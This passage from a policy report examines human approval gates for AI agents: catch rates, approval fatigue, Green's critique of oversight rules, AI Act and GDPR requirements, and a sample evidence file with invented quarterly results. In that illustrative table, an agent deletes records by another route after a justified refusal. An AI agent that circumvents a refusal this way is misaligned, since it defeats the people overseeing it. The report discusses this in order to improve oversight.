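Anthropic and Perplexity sell agents, and an agent that asks for approval less often is more useful to customers. Neither company supported its warning about fatigue with a measured catch rate, although Anthropic published one in August. Their shared position is still credible because it agrees with the experiments on repetition and rarity. But in Yan's study, fewer prompts alone did not raise the share of overreach that people blocked, so a standard that only required fewer prompts would not be enough.

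Anthropic also objected to NIST's definition of a security incident, which centres on events that happen "without lawful authority". An agent can do damage using access that its user granted. Careless approval makes this problem worse, because once someone has clicked "allow" on a harmful deletion, the deletion looks authorised and a security team using that definition might not record it. The company would then lose its best evidence that the gate had failed.

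NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that established security practices need adapting to them. NIST has not turned the responses into a rule on approval. Any resulting standard would be voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that courts would probably use it to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, and that insurers and government buyers would adopt it too. Its wording would therefore matter a great deal, because companies could meet a requirement for "human approval" with a log but would have to test their reviewers if the standard required a measured catch rate.

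### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and finds that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which experiments show people do badly. The policies still let an agency adopt a faulty algorithm by assigning someone to review its output, which makes the system look legitimate. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

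A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how blame can fall on the person supervising an automated system. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal crash investigators found that she had failed to watch the road, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little about the complacency that develops when people supervise automation.

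Defenders of oversight rules reply that someone has to answer for a decision. An applicant refused a bank loan needs a person who will listen, can reverse the decision, and can explain it in court if necessary. A procedure can't do this, and if no rule names a responsible person, the bank can say the computer decided.

That reply is much stronger for appeals than for approvals. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Half of the people wronged by those errors file an appeal, and so do 0.5% of everyone else. The reviewer receives about 550 appeals, of which 50 are justified, or 1 in 11. An approver checking every decision beforehand would find an error in 1 of 1,000. The person appealing also points out what went wrong, which an approver has to discover alone. But an appeal comes after the harm, so it can't replace prevention when an agent is about to delete something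 permanently.

Green's evidence doesn't show that every human gate fails, and catch rates varied widely in the studies described earlier. His remedy allows for gates that work. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would review both before the agency could go ahead. A company with an internal coding agent has no public to consult, but it can require its approving team to show a catch rate to someone independent. It can also protect its reviewers by not holding them responsible for misses that its own tests predicted, since it accepted that risk when it kept the gate.

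### Whether a model can fill a role meant for a person

The AI Act requires the overseer of a high-risk system to be a natural person, so a model can't fill that role, however low its error rate. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but it doesn't otherwise require a person to approve every action. For other high-risk systems, a company could plausibly let a model approve routine actions while a trained person monitors the system and can override or stop it.

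The person would have to be able to stop the system in practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. If an overseer checks once an hour, an agent making 50 changes a minute can make 3,000 before anyone stops it. The company could limit how many changes the agent makes between checks.

Data protection law is stricter. If one model proposes to close a customer's account and a second approves it, the decision is still solely automated. It remains so if a person confirms the second model's verdicts in bulk without any actual influence on individual cases. The company then needs one of the Article 22 exceptions in the EU and has to provide the safeguards in the UK.

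Financial auditors readily accept automated controls because an ordinary program applies the same rule every time. An auditor can test it a few times and rely on it until someone changes it. A language model acting as the approver is harder to rely on, because it may judge two wordings of the same request differently and its vendor may replace it with a newer version. The company would have to test it repeatedly, as it would a person. The company should also ensure that the developer who instructs the agent can't rewrite the approver's instructions, since that would let one person control both the agent's requests and their approval.

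### A short evidence file

The IAPP lists missing documentation of human oversight among the gaps in companies' preparations for the AI Act. A company can fill this gap with one page per gate. The page for the customer database gate might look like the following example, which uses invented results for January to March.

| Entry | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The gate stops at least 80% of the deletions and overwrites that the owner would refuse and at most 2% of those she would allow, and covers at least 95% of them all | The team wrote the claim before January |
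| Coverage | 10,000 of 10,310 deletions and overwrites went through the gate (97%) | The agent's own log contains the same 10,310 actions |
| Planted tests | Approvers refused 88 of 100 (95% confidence interval: 80% to 93%) | Someone outside the team wrote the tests, and the owner judged them in advance |
| Delay | Median 4 minutes, mean 20 minutes, slowest 5% over 90 minutes | The figures include nights, weekends and unanswered requests |
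| Refusals and what followed | Approvers refused 130 real requests, and the owner agreed with 9. After those 9, the agent found an acceptable alternative six times, the user dropped the task twice, and the agent deleted the records another way once | The final state of the database matches the account |
| Next review | 30 June | The agent loses its permission to delete if nobody renews it |

The gate performs as claimed. It mistakenly refused 121 safe requests, about 1.2% of the total safe requests, and the lower end of the interval for its catch rate is just above 80%. However, the entry on refusals shows that one of the nine justified refusals failed to prevent the deletion, a problem not reflected in the catch rate. The team should narrow the agent's permissions to close the route that allowed the deletion.

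A formal gate could produce the same 9,870 approvals, each with a name and a time, so an auditor who saw only those could not tell the two gates apart. The planted tests would help distinguish them because they reveal a gate's catch rate. The file should also record which agent version and prompt design the tests used, because changing either can make the results out of date.

The company has to keep the underlying logs long enough to support the file. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months. If a company kept only that minimum and reviewed its gate once a year, half of the year's logs would be gone before the review.

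Some companies may hesitate to record a poor catch rate because an opposing lawyer could later obtain it, and the risk is greater if the company does nothing about the result. But a company that doesn't test its reviewers can show only a log of approvals, and the Amsterdam court wanted to know more about Uber's reviewers than whether they had taken part. A record of a 50% catch rate in March, a new prompt in April and an 85% catch rate in June is better evidence of care than thousands of untested approvals.
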